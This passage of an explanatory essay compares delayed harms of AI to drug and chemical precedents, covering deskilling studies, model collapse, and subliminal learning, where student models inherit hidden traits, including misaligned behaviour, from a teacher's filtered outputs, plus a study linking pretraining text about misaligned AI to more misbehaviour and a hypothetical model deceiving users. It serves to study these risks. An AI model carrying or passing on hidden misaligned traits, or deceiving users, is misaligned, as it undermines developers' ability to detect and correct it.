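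A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 did not find the same loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they had it, and after it was taken away. The researchers counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

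| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the AI than before they had it. But the inexperienced doctors were still learning, and they reached the third phase an average of about 17 months after the first, so ordinary improvement could have hidden a loss. Three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in that phase. The experienced doctors didn't benefit from the AI, which suggests that they may not have relied on it much and so were unlikely to become dependent on it.

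The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Budzyń and colleagues estimate that exposure to AI multiplied the odds of finding an adenoma by 0.69 (confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). The corresponding figure for polyps among the experienced Norwegian doctors is 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12). If the two measures are comparable, a true value of about 0.8 would fit both intervals.

Pedersen and colleagues, who include Yuichi Mori from the Polish study, offer another way to reconcile the results. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so the effect may fade once the AI is gone. Both teams cite an eye-tracking experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less when AI was helping them. If the Polish doctors had got used to waiting for a box on the screen, they might have searched less actively on days without one, and might recover the habit after a few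 weeks without AI. That would be a change in attention more than a lost skill, though it would still harm patients on the days without AI.

Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which unassisted detection did not decline after AI was introduced. They warn that doctors may simply have improved over such a long period. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one.

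### Learning with AI and then working without it

The evidence is stronger for skills that people never learn. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised experiment with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. Some practised mathematics with GPT Base, which worked like an ordinary chatbot, and others practised without AI. A third group used GPT Tutor, which had safeguards such as giving hints rather than answers. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI can harm learning*, when the researchers took the AI away, students who had used GPT Base did 17% worse than the group without AI. GPT Tutor's safeguards largely prevented this loss.

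These students learned less from practice than their classmates did, probably because many used the chatbot to get answers. They had not forgotten mathematics they already knew. Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education* reports that students who used AI were too optimistic about what they had learned. The experiment can't show whether they caught up later, or whether years of such practice would leave them further behind.

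*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a similar test on working programmers. Fifty-two people, nearly all with at least four years of coding experience, had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 and had not finished the tasks significantly faster on average.

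The gap was largest on debugging questions. Shen and Tamkin attribute this to the errors that programmers without AI ran into and had to fix themselves. People also need debugging skills to check AI-written code, so the programmers who relied on AI most may be the least able to notice its mistakes.

Quiz scores varied widely with how people used the assistant, at least in this small sample. Four people who had it write the code averaged 39%. Seven who asked it only about concepts and wrote the code themselves averaged 65%. The two who had it write the code and then questioned it until they understood averaged 86%. Shen and Tamkin did not assign people to these approaches, so more curious or more able programmers may have chosen the ones that scored higher. The quiz also came right after at most 35 minutes of work with a single library, so it is weak evidence of a programmer's skill after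 a year on the job.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports larger experiments on a skill that people already had. In the first, adults solved fraction problems with or without GPT-5. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems. People who had used AI solved 57% of them, compared with 74% for the control group.

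Much of that gap may have come from a design flaw. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but people in the AI group could pass by copying its answers. That removed 43 of 163 people from the control group and only 6 of 191 from the AI group, so the remaining control group was probably better at fractions to begin with. In a second experiment, they decided whom to exclude using a test given before the AI was available. The AI group solved 71% of the problems and the control group 77%, so the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, but it remained statistically significant.

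The loss was concentrated among the 61% of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, almost the same as the control group. People chose how to use the AI, though the groups had done about equally well on the test beforehand. The control group probably did better because they had just practised eleven problems by hand, and because the others had got used to quick answers and gave up sooner. A 15-minute session is unlikely to have erased anyone's knowledge of fractions. The evidence on giving up is weaker, because the difference in skipped problems was not significant overall in the second experiment.

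Other work from 2026 mostly agrees that it matters how people use AI. In the logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked for AI help did worse once it was gone, and people asked for it more often when it was cheap. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 competitive programmers on an open practice site from 2018 to 2025. A practice pattern associated with AI use was correlated with slower improvement among most users, but not among those who had qualified for elite contests. The study suggests that contests held without AI select people who use it alongside practice rather than in place of it.

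Some learners may even do better later because they trained with AI. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) looked back at the independent work of six endoscopists and found better quality measures among those who had trained with AI. Six doctors are too few to establish that the training helped, but a system that points out what beginners miss could plausibly teach them to see it.

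Records of AI use are unlikely to reveal this dependence. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that such records are much better evidence of how people use existing skills than of how they acquire new ones. Experiments can measure learning, but only on a small scale. A company could therefore see its programmers complete more work every month and not know what the newest ones could do without the AI.

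Researchers may also find it increasingly hard to recruit people who will work without AI. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of participants used AI when the rules forbade it. In the second, about 25% did so despite a stricter warning. The researchers had to switch to another recruitment platform and check screen recordings.

### When an organisation loses its fallback

An organisation can become dependent on AI even if nobody in it loses a skill. Suppose a translation agency has 20 translators who each translate 20 pages a day, or 400 in total. It brings in AI to write the drafts and keeps five translators to check them. Output stays at 400 pages, and the five remain excellent translators. If the AI stops working, they can translate only 100 pages a day by hand. Testing their skills would not reveal this shortfall, because it comes from having 15 fewer translators.

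Doctorow predicts a harm of this kind, in which AI disappears after the workers it replaced have retired or retrained. Part of the risk that Catherine Menon, a computer scientist, describes in the Science Media Centre's collection is also of this kind, with a cyberattack suddenly depriving a hospital of its AI. Rehiring takes time, especially if firms have also stopped training juniors. A safety plan can have the same weakness. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest shutting a system down if it fails to pass verification again, and other formal designs hand control to a simpler backup, but either plan works only if someone or something can still take over.

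None of the experiments above tests for this. Researchers could measure how well doctors at the Polish centres worked without AI only because the centres were in a trial and kept doing some colonoscopies without it. An organisation that uses AI every day has no such figures unless it switches the AI off from time to time. Counting its remaining staff would be a start, but would not show whether they still have the equipment, instructions and authority to do the work.

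### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT's model menu. Many users objected, and some described the change as losing a friend or a partner. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days. Chief executive Sam Altman admitted that the company had underestimated how much the things people liked about GPT-4o mattered to them. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, and users protested again.

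The company had records of how often people used GPT-4o, but it could not easily distinguish frequent users who found the model handy from those who felt they couldn't do without it. Their attachment became clearer when the company removed the model. The reaction is also consistent with the trial by Kirk and colleagues, in which distress about separation rose mainly as its end approached.

The protests don't show that GPT-4o harmed the people who protested, because people also grieve when they lose something good, such as a local library. To establish dependence, researchers would need to know whether these users became worse off than similar people who had never used GPT-4o, and for how long. Online complaints can't show how common the distress was, because people who didn't mind the change had little reason to post. Some users were also annoyed for practical reasons, such as having to rewrite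 prompts, and others may have disliked GPT-5 more than they missed GPT-4o.

### When losing a skill does no harm

The best objection is that people lose skills whenever a better tool comes along, and are usually right not to mind. Few people who own a calculator practise long division. Allan Tucker, an AI professor quoted by the Science Media Centre, says someone might ask why the loss matters if doctors with AI find more cancer. The same argument applies to denosumab, since a patient who never misses an injection gets the protection without the rebound.

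For colonoscopy, it is possible to work out roughly how reliable the AI has to be. Let b be the detection rate before AI, a the rate with AI, and u the rate without AI after some skill has gone. If doctors have to do a fraction p of their work without AI, the average detection rate is (1 − p)a + pu. When AI raises the rate above b, this average stays at least as high as b as long as

p ≤ (a − b)/(a − u)

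Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of colonoscopies with AI and 36.7% without it. The first row of the table shows the case where AI use had not yet affected the 36.7% rate but then lowers unaided detection by six percentage points, as it may have done in Poland. The second shows the case where the trial doctors' unaided rate had already fallen by six points when the researchers measured it. The third uses the Polish figures.

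| Case | Before AI (b) | With AI (a) | Without AI, after loss (u) | Largest share of work without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trials at face value | 36.7% | 44.7% | 30.7% | 57% |
| Trials with loss already included | 42.7% | 44.7% | 36.7% | 25% |
| Polish centres | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% | None |

In the first two cases, the AI could be unavailable for weeks every year and patients would still be better off on average, even with less skilful doctors. In the third, patients would be worse off even if the AI never failed, because doctors using it did worse than they used to without it. The reply therefore depends on comparing the assisted worker with the same worker before AI, which is impossible if nobody measured the earlier performance.

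An average is also the wrong measure when a single failure can be disastrous. A pilot who relies on automation and has forgotten how to land by hand may be safer on every flight except the one where the automation fails. And if thousands of organisations use the same AI, an outage leaves them all without it at once, so they can't borrow staff from one another.

The reply is weakest where people are supposed to check the AI's work. Programmers still need to be able to debug when the AI is available, because somebody has to notice its mistakes. Losing that skill doesn't matter if the AI is so reliable that checking adds nothing. Otherwise, the skill is part of what makes the tool safe to use, and it has to be maintained even if the tool is usually right. Mori told Scientific American that there is currently no established way to prevent deskilling. However, the results from GPT Tutor and from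 people who asked for hints suggest that design can help learners.

### How well the match holds

This harm resembles denosumab's most closely in how it stays hidden. Students and programmers who worked with AI showed a deficit only when they had to work without it. But a student who fails to learn something has not undergone an adaptation like the one in a patient's bones, and nothing rebounds when the AI is removed. The grade for unlearned skill is "laboratory-only" because researchers supplied the AI and decided when to remove it, though Bastani's experiment comes close to "demonstrated" because it took place in real classes.

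Researchers have observed lost skill, measured as worse unaided performance, in real use only in Poland, and it is not yet established that AI caused it. If the effect fades after a few weeks without AI, it also differs from denosumab's, which worsens over the months after the last dose wears off. The loss of a fallback is not established either, although little more than arithmetic is needed to see how it would happen. GPT-4o's withdrawal showed that some users were attached to it, but not that they were worse off than if they had never used it.

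Researchers still don't know what determines the delay with AI. Longer use of denosumab seems to make the rebound worse, but none of these studies randomly assigned people to different lengths of AI use before taking it away. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works some periods with AI and some without. If some doctors had AI for a month and others for a year, such a trial could also show whether the loss grows with use and how long recovery takes.

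## Harm passed to later models

Diethylstilbestrol (DES) is a synthetic oestrogen that doctors began giving to pregnant women in the 1940s, mainly to prevent miscarriage. In the 1960s, doctors at a Boston hospital diagnosed vaginal cancer in seven patients aged 15 to 22, the hospital's first cases in that age group. According to *Exposure to Endocrine Disrupting Chemicals and Risk of Breast Cancer*, a study of the patients and their families then linked the cancers to DES, which the mothers had taken during pregnancy.

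Arthur Herbst and colleagues published the link in 1971. They used a case-control study, which compares the histories of people who have a disease with those of similar people who don't. Almost all of the patients' mothers had taken DES while pregnant, and none of the mothers in the comparison group had. This design suits rare and late harms because researchers don't have to follow thousands of healthy people for decades. The hospital had prescribed DES to 675 other patients in the same period, so the cancer was rare even among exposed daughters.

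*Cancer of the vagina* (2021) links the cancer to exposure in the first 16 weeks of pregnancy and puts most diagnoses between the ages of 14 and 22. A review of 420 cases found a small second peak at 42. Other harms also took decades to appear. In a long follow-up, Hoover and colleagues (2011) found that exposed daughters had more infertility, more complications in their own pregnancies and more breast cancer than unexposed women. Researchers are still following these families. *Risk of clear-cell adenocarcinoma of the vagina and cervix among US women* (White, Weir and colleagues, 2022) used cancer registries to measure the risk as the daughters aged. *Benign and Malignant Outcomes in the Offspring of Females Exposed In Utero* (Titus, Hatch and colleagues, 2024) studied the daughters' own children.

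Even a lifetime of check-ups on the mothers would not have revealed the cancer.

Something similar could happen with AI if one model affects the next. Developers can train a new model partly on the outputs of earlier ones, and each step in such a chain is a model generation. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) lists several ways these chains arise, including when developers generate training text with a model, refine a model on its own outputs, or collect web pages that other models wrote. Even if the first model in a chain passes every test, a later one could lack something the first one had, or have a trait that nobody meant to give it.

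### How a chain of models loses variety

The first of these possibilities is called model collapse. The idea comes from Shumailov and colleagues, who found in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (*Nature*, 2024) that when each model learns from the previous model's outputs, the models gradually lose information about the original data, starting with whatever is rare in it.

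A normal distribution, or bell curve, is enough to show how this works. Suppose a quantity is normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², which measures how spread out the values are. The first model is a normal distribution fitted to n = 100 real values by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make those values most probable. The fitted mean is the sample average, x̄, and the fitted variance is the average squared distance from x̄. The second model is fitted in the same way to 100 values drawn from the first, the third to 100 values drawn from the second, and so on.

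The fitted variance tends to be too small because x̄ comes from the same sample. It is usually closer to the sampled values than the true mean is, so distances measured from it are shorter. The exact relation is

(1/n) Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² = (1/n) Σ(xᵢ − μ)² − (x̄ − μ)²

On average, the first term on the right equals σ² and the second equals σ²/n. The expected variance after one generation is therefore (1 − 1/n)σ², and after t generations it is

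(1 − 1/n)ᵗσ²

With 100 samples, the chain loses 1% of its variance each time and has about 60% left after 50 generations (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605).

Rare values disappear much faster than the variance shrinks. In the original distribution, about one draw in 370 is at least three standard deviations from the mean. With 60% of the variance left, only about one draw in 8,700 is that far out, assuming the mean hasn't moved. But the mean does move, because each fit adds a new error to the last one. After 50 generations, it is typically about 0.6 of the original standard deviation from where it began.

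The textbook correction for the bias is to divide by 99 instead of 100. This keeps the expected variance constant but doesn't prevent collapse. With 100 samples, the estimated variance is typically about 14% too high or too low, and a 14% rise followed by a 14% fall leaves 98% of the original. Nearly every chain shrinks this way, while a few grow enough to keep the average constant. After 50 generations, the median chain keeps about 60% of its variance with the correction and about 36% without it. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) also finds that biased estimation makes collapse faster. Eventually the variance converges to zero and every sample has the same value, as *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) describes.

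The 14% error also makes the problem hard to catch early, because a tester comparing the first generation with real data could not distinguish a 1% loss from sampling noise.

### Replacing real data or adding to it

The calculation above assumes that each generation discards all earlier data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that developers can keep those data. They found that if synthetic data accumulate alongside the real data, collapse no longer occurs and the error stays below a fixed bound.

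The bell curve example shows why. Suppose each generation adds 100 synthetic values to the pool and the next model fits the whole pool. By generation k, the newest batch is only 1/k of the data, and the expected loss of variance in that generation is 1/k² percent. That is 1% at first, then 0.25%, then 0.11%. However many generations follow, these expected losses add up to no more than π²/6 percent, or about 1.6%.

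| Generation | Expected variance left, real data replaced | Expected variance left, synthetic data added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| 10 | 90.4% | 98.5% |
| 50 | 60.5% | 98.4% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 98.4% |

This protection requires more computation, because by generation 50 the model has to fit 5,000 values instead of 100. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* describes a variant that needs less computation, in which the data accumulate but each model trains on only a sample of them. The error still levels off.

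Other researchers dispute how much accumulation helps. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* cites work arguing that accumulation only delays collapse, and a result in which collapse persists even when developers mix real and synthetic data. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that accumulation can leave the final model worse than one trained on real data alone.

Some of this disagreement is about what "collapse" means, and Gerstgrasser and colleagues warn that researchers use the word in different ways. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) defines total collapse as losing all information about the original distribution. The chain in the right-hand column never comes close to that. But it ends at 98.4%, while a model that stopped at the first 100 real values would have 99.0%, so the synthetic data did slight harm and no good, which a looser definition might count as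 collapse.

By 2026, researchers agreed more about the extremes of synthetic and real training data than about the mixtures in between. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) treats collapse as inevitable when models train only on synthetic data. It says that collapse typically appears within a few generations if too little fresh real data is added, and cites a proof that a high enough share of real data keeps training stable. The share needed depends on the model and on the quality of the synthetic data.

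Commercial developers probably don't replace all their human writing with model output, since they have every reason to keep it. They can also filter what their models generate, a step that Gerstgrasser and colleagues left for future work. The effect depends on what the filter selects for. A program that checks generated solutions to mathematics problems and keeps the correct ones adds information that the model didn't have, so the next model may improve. A filter that keeps whatever looks typical removes information, which can make the next model worse. In the bell-curve example, discarding every value more than two standard deviations from the mean removes about 23% of the variance in one generation, even with unlimited samples. After five generations, only 28% of the original variance is left.

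The evidence for model collapse comes from mathematics and from experiments in which researchers trained a chain of models, each on the output of the one before. It shows that collapse happens when generated data replaces real data, but not that any commercial model has lost variety this way. A developer who keeps real data and filters sensibly may never encounter collapse.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

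A later model can also acquire a preference from an earlier model's output. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) gave a model an instruction such as "You love owls" and then prompted it to continue lists of random numbers. They discarded every reply that contained anything except numbers in the right format. Then they trained a fresh copy of the same original model, without the instruction, on the remaining numbers. When prompted to name its favourite animal, this second model produced "owl" much more often than it had before the training.

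The first model is called the teacher and the second the student. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and less consistently in open models. They also found it with computer code and written reasoning in place of numbers.

Training on numbers might change a model's favourite animal for reasons unrelated to the teacher's preference, so these experiments need a control student that learns from a teacher with no preference. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that training on data from a neutral teacher can shift how likely a model is to name a given animal. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) includes such controls in experiments with models that process both text and images. After training on numbers alone, students whose teachers had a favourite animal or colour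 represented unrelated pictures as more like that favourite. The shift averaged 5.4% of the distance to real pictures of the favourite. Students of neutral teachers showed almost no shift.

Cloud and colleagues also tried students that started from a different base model than the teacher, and the preference did not transfer. They proved a theorem that helps explain this. In a simplified version, suppose the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting weights by a small change Δ. On any set of inputs, this changes the outputs by roughly JΔ, where J is a matrix recording how sensitive each output is to each weight. If the student takes one small step to bring its outputs closer to the teacher's, its own weights change in proportion to JᵀJΔ. The dot product of the two changes is then proportional to

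Δ · JᵀJΔ = ‖JΔ‖²

This can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the inputs are about. The argument fails if the two models start from different weights, because the same Δ would not mean the same thing in both. It also doesn't show how far the student moves or whether it acquires a particular preference.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) found that telling a teacher to love cats shifts its internal activity in a roughly constant direction, and that the student learns to shift its own activity in nearly the same direction. Removing this shift from the teacher while it generated numbers eliminated nearly all of the effect on the student. The shift affects what the model says about cats and also which numbers it picks, in ways peculiar to that model. A filter removes any mention of cats but leaves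 the pattern in the numbers, which another copy of the same model can learn from.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested how much of that pattern comes from which numbers the teacher uses most. They replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that had the same frequencies but no order or context. This preserved 40% to 92% of the effect in small Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in larger OLMo models.

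### How closely related the models have to be

Tang and colleagues also found that the teacher and student don't strictly have to share a base. They trained thousands of students, varying the starting weights, the order of the original training data and the type of model. They counted a student as a success if it favoured the teacher's animal more than every control student did.

| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median increase among successes (percentage points) |
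|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Even the low success rates are above chance, so some of the trait passes between unrelated models. But the typical effect is less than a tenth as large as between identical ones. A company that trains its next model from the same base as its current one, on data the current one generated, has more reason to worry than a company whose training data happens to include a competitor's output.

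Ordinary sentences may carry traits to a wider range of models than numbers can. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier experiments in which teacher models with a particular preference answered everyday questions. A filter removed references to the preference, but student models from a different family still acquired it. Follow-up work found that people and AI judges could often identify the preference from the filtered answers, so the filter had missed some hints that a better one might catch.

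### The low-rank critique and the replies to it

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, June 2026) argues that subliminal learning depends on fine-tuning with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. This method takes fewer computing resources than full fine-tuning, in which every weight can change freely. LoRA leaves the model's original weights alone and adds a correction to each weight matrix. The correction is the product of two thin matrices, and its rank is the number of independent directions in which it can change the original.

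Nief and colleagues trained open models, mainly Qwen2.5-7B, on 10,000 examples at many ranks. Transfer was strongest at middle ranks and weak at very low and high ones. The best rank was 8 for cats and 64 for eagles, while a preference for dolphins didn't transfer at any rank. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer under full fine-tuning in three models, but they took this as a clue to how the effect works, not a reason to dismiss it.

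The second part of the critique is that the effect depends on context. At rank 32, students trained with Qwen's default system prompt, a short text that tells the model what it is, named the wolf in 50.4% of answers when the same prompt was present. Without it, they did so in 12.9%, not far above the untrained model's 8.9%. Much of the effect depended on the word "Qwen" in the prompt. When the researchers switched off the correction at that word alone, the preference disappeared or became much weaker.

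Several groups have since answered the first part. Feng and colleagues attribute the weak transfer at very low ranks to the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Low ranks need a higher learning rate, but Nief and colleagues had used the same one for every rank. When Feng and colleagues tuned the rate separately for each rank, transfer was strongest at the lowest ranks and weakened as rank increased. After training on 25,800 sequences, a student with a rank-1 correction named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. Full fine-tuning could also transfer the preference, but it needed orders of magnitude more data than low-rank training.

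Tang and colleagues found transfer with full fine-tuning in a small Pythia model, and Amjith and colleagues found it in a larger one trained on 100,000 number sequences. Amjith and colleagues connected the student to an image generator and asked for "My favorite animal." When the teacher model had a preference for cats, the share of cat pictures rose by 21.4 percentage points for fully fine-tuned students and 9.9 points for students trained with LoRA. The test used only two students and an indirect measure, but the result is hard to explain if full fine-tuning prevents transfer.

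The strong claim in the title of Nief and colleagues' paper no longer holds, but they were right that low-rank training (LoRA) makes the effect much easier to produce. That offers limited reassurance, because LoRA is common in commercial fine-tuning services and large developers have plenty of data. Their finding about context has held up better. Vo and colleagues also found it in a longer experiment, in which student models that mentioned owls under the default prompt never did so when the prompt was empty.

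Researchers also disagree about how to prevent transfer. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* recommends a penalty, strongest at the start of training, that keeps the student's behaviour close to the original model's, and reports that it substantially reduces the trait. Feng and colleagues found that several similar penalties made transfer stronger. In one case, a student with a rank-256 correction barely acquired the teacher's preference until they added a penalty on large changes. They suggest that such penalties favour simple solutions, and that adopting the preference may be a simpler way to predict the teacher's numbers than memorizing them. The two groups used different penalties and schedules, which could explain the conflict, but developers can't safely assume that keeping a model close to its starting point will prevent transfer.

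### What happens further down the chain

All of these experiments stop after one student, but Vo and colleagues continued for ten generations. They trained three teachers to prefer owls, then trained a fresh copy of the original model on each teacher's numbers, another fresh copy on that student's numbers, and so on. Only the teachers were trained on text about owls.

The teachers mentioned owls in every answer to questions about choosing an animal. The first students did so in 55.6% of answers, and the tenth generation in 21.1%. The untreated model never mentioned owls in 300 answers. After the first step, each generation's rate averaged about 90% of the previous one's. The trait faded over ten generations of number-only training but didn't disappear.

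Vo and colleagues also measured how far each student's internal activity had moved in the teachers' direction. By generation ten, the shift was still 57.5% of the teacher's level, much higher than behaviour alone would suggest. With an empty system prompt, the tenth-generation students never mentioned owls, so a tester who used only that prompt would have concluded that the trait was gone. Yet the internal measure remained positive on every question. Adding the difference in activity between one of these students and the original model to the original's activity made the original mention owls, even without a system prompt.

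These three chains are not a fair sample, because Vo and colleagues chose two of the teachers for having most of their output pass the filter. A teacher whose output mostly failed the filter produced students that never acquired the trait. Eight teachers trained the same way, differing only by chance, all mentioned owls every time, but the share of their output that passed the filter ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. Each student also started again from the original model. A trait might grow stronger if developers kept training the same model instead, but Vo and colleagues leave testing this for later work. They cite an experiment by Roe and colleagues with ordinary text and seven traits, which also restarted each time. Most of those traits faded or held steady, and in the few runs where one grew stronger, the model's writing got worse.

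Cloud and colleagues reported that filtered data can transmit misaligned behaviour as well as harmless traits, such as a preference for owls. But nobody has followed a dangerous trait through ten generations of models.

### Training text about AI that misbehaves

Subliminal learning requires data from a teacher model that already has the trait. A model might also learn to misbehave from text that openly describes misbehaviour. The text used in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, includes novels about murderous computers and research papers about deceptive AI. A model trained on thousands of such accounts might learn to predict that AI systems will act that way, and then act that way itself.

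Tang and colleagues show that a description can instil a preference. To make some of their teacher models, they generated documents that presented a particular animal as the one people love most, and fine-tuned small models on them. The models then favoured that animal. When the documents expressed the preference in the first person, the teachers developed a stronger preference but passed less of it on to their students.

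In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice and colleagues tested the idea directly by pretraining otherwise similar models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on different amounts of text about AI. Extra documents about misaligned AI led to more misaligned behaviour, while extra documents about well-behaved AI led to less. Later training weakened these differences but did not remove them. This is good evidence that such text can affect a model's behaviour, but much weaker evidence about how much of today's models' misbehaviour comes from it. The researchers added large numbers of artificial documents, and a model's answers in a test may not match its conduct in use.

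If one model deceives its users and journalists write about it, the articles may end up in the next model's training data, and they may stay online long after the first model is retired. Nobody has measured whether real reports of this kind make later models worse. They could even improve later models if they describe the deception as a failure and explain how the developer corrected it.

### How far the comparison with DES goes

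| Case | What passes on | What happens over further generations | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| DES | The drug itself, during pregnancy | One exposure, with effects decades later | Demonstrated |
| Model collapse, real data replaced | A narrower set of examples | The loss compounds | Laboratory-only |
| Subliminal learning | Statistical patterns in the teacher's output | The trait faded over ten generations | Laboratory-only |
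| Text about misbehaving AI | Descriptions of how AI acts | Not tested | Laboratory-only |

Model collapse is the worst match for DES. A daughter's cancer came from one exposure before birth, not from damage that built up over generations of exposed women. In model collapse, each generation of models loses a little more. This makes it closer to doxorubicin's damage to the heart, with generations corresponding to doses and real data to repair. The claim that collapse is already harming commercial models has been argued but not demonstrated.

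Subliminal learning is a closer parallel, because a trait passes to the next model while that model is being trained, and inspecting the training data may not reveal it. But the teacher in these experiments has the trait itself, whereas the mothers did not have their daughters' cancer. A developer who examined the teacher thoroughly could therefore find the problem before training a student, if they knew what to look for. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) reports that a student may acquire a related trait instead of the teacher's own, so a test for the teacher's trait alone can miss it.

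Amjith and colleagues have a method for finding a student's hidden trait without having to ask the student the right question. They compare the changes in the student's weights with the directions that represent 12,688 English words and rank the words by how well they match. The hidden trait ranked first for 24 of 30 students and in the top ten for the other six. The method worked even for colours, which never appeared in the pictures. It did less well with students whose teachers hated something, where words like "disgusting" ranked first and the hated thing was often missing. A dangerous trait such as a willingness to deceive might not correspond to any single word.

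The biggest difference from DES is that an AI developer can shorten the delay. Nobody could find out sooner what a newborn girl's health would be at 20, but the delay with AI lasts only until somebody trains the next model, which a developer can do in advance. Before releasing a model or using its output, the developer could train one small student on that output and a control student on a neutral model's output, then compare the two. Vo and colleagues ran each of their training jobs on a single rented graphics processor. A small student may not behave like the full-sized successor. The test would also have to use the same base model, a realistic amount of data and several different prompts.

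## Harm that remains after a system is withdrawn

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine that manufacturers began putting in refrigerators around 1930. Unlike earlier refrigerants, they would not poison people or catch fire if they leaked. Thomas Midgley, the chemist who led their development, demonstrated this to an audience by inhaling some and breathing out over a candle, which went out. Companies later used CFCs in air conditioners, aerosol cans and insulating foam.

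Midgley was right that CFCs were safe to handle. They hardly react with anything, but this means almost nothing near the ground destroys them. They drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, which shields the surface from that light. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed this mechanism in 1974, and British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, a treaty restricting these chemicals, in 1987. Rich countries ended nearly all CFC production by 1996 and developing countries by 2010.

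The ozone hole still opens every year. The 2022 assessment by the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme projected that ozone would return to 1980 levels by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The next full assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), and may revise those dates. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes research suggesting that emissions from chemical manufacturing, along with space debris, could delay recovery by up to a decade.

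### Why the stock matters more than the release

If nobody releases any more of a gas, the amount left after t years is

S(t) = S₀e^(−t/τ)

Here S₀ is the starting amount of the gas and τ is its lifetime, the time the gas takes to fall to about 37% of that amount. The lifetime is about 52 years for CFC-11, which manufacturers used mostly in foam, and about 102 years for CFC-12, which they used mostly for cooling.

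| Years after the last release | CFC-11 left | CFC-12 left |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 83% | 91% |
| 50 | 38% | 61% |
| 100 | 15% | 38% |

While releases continue, the equation for doxorubicin applies, with the stock of gas in place of damage and 1/τ in place of the repair rate. Suppose the atmosphere holds 100 units of a gas with a 50-year lifetime. Sunlight destroys about 2 units a year and factories release 5, so the stock grows by 3. If a treaty halves the release to 2.5, the damage still gets worse, because the stock keeps growing until it levels off at 125 units. Even a total ban would reduce the stock by only 2% in its first year.

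The damage in any one year is also a poor guide to how much of a harmful substance remains. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 ozone hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest since 1979, which the UN's Ozone Secretariat attributes mainly to an unusually strong ring of cold winds around Antarctica. Ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica have fallen about a third of the way back to their level before the hole appeared, so the larger hole does not mean that the treaty has collapsed. The 2026 hole peaked at 10.5 million square miles. A NASA ozone scientist quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) estimates that it would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if those substances were still at their 2000 level.

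To apply this to AI, we need to know what a withdrawn system leaves behind, what removes those remnants, and whether the harm lasts as long as they do.

### Published weights

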